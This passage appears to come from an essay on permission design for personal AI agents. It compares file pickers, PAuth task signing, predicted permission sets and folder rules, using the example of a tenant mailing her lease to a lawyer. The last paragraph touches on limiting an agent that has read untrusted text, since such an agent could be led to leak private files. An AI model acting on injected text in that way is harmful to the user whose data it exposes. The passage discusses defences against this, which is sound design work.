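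The number of decisions also depends on the task. The tenant who sends two files to her lawyer makes three selections, one for each file and one for the address. With PAuth she could sign one task, but she would still have to check both files and the address in its text. For a yearly summary of hundreds of receipts, a rule for one folder is much less work than either method, but one careless rule exposes much more.

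### Combining selection with other methods

Prediction is safer when it is used only to order the user's choices. A model could put the three most likely leases at the top of the tenant's picker. If the prediction were wrong, she would only have to scroll, whereas a system that granted access automatically would give the agent the wrong file.

*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes a model that predicts a whole set of permissions, which the user can approve together. The model accounts for dependencies between actions, so it never rates placing an order as more likely to be acceptable than using the credit card, which the order requires. Approving a set is quicker than making each selection, but the model chooses the permissions and the user only confirms them.

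A system could also use selections to propose better rules. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could offer a rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. Choices from a picker would suit this well because each already identifies a particular contact. After the tenant had picked her lawyer several times, the system could offer to let the agent write to that address every week until a set date.

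The task description could determine whether the agent may change a file the user has picked, the question that troubled Flatpak's developers. Given "summarize my lease," a model like Noyan's could make the file handle read-only. If it wrongly withheld write access, the system could ask the user about that one file. In PAuth, a picker could supply the lease and the lawyer's address, so the tenant wouldn't have to check values that the agent had looked up. PAuth could then check amounts that can't be selected in a picker, such as a quarter of next month's balance.

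Limits on combined access would help control where an agent sends the contents of a chosen file. If the tenant's agent had read her lease and an inspection report from a stranger, a limit like Parkinson and colleagues' would then stop it from opening web pages. Taken literally, the same limit would also stop it from emailing her lawyer, because that task involves private data, untrusted text and an outgoing message. To allow the email, the system would have to treat a message to a recipient she had picked as safer than open access to the web.
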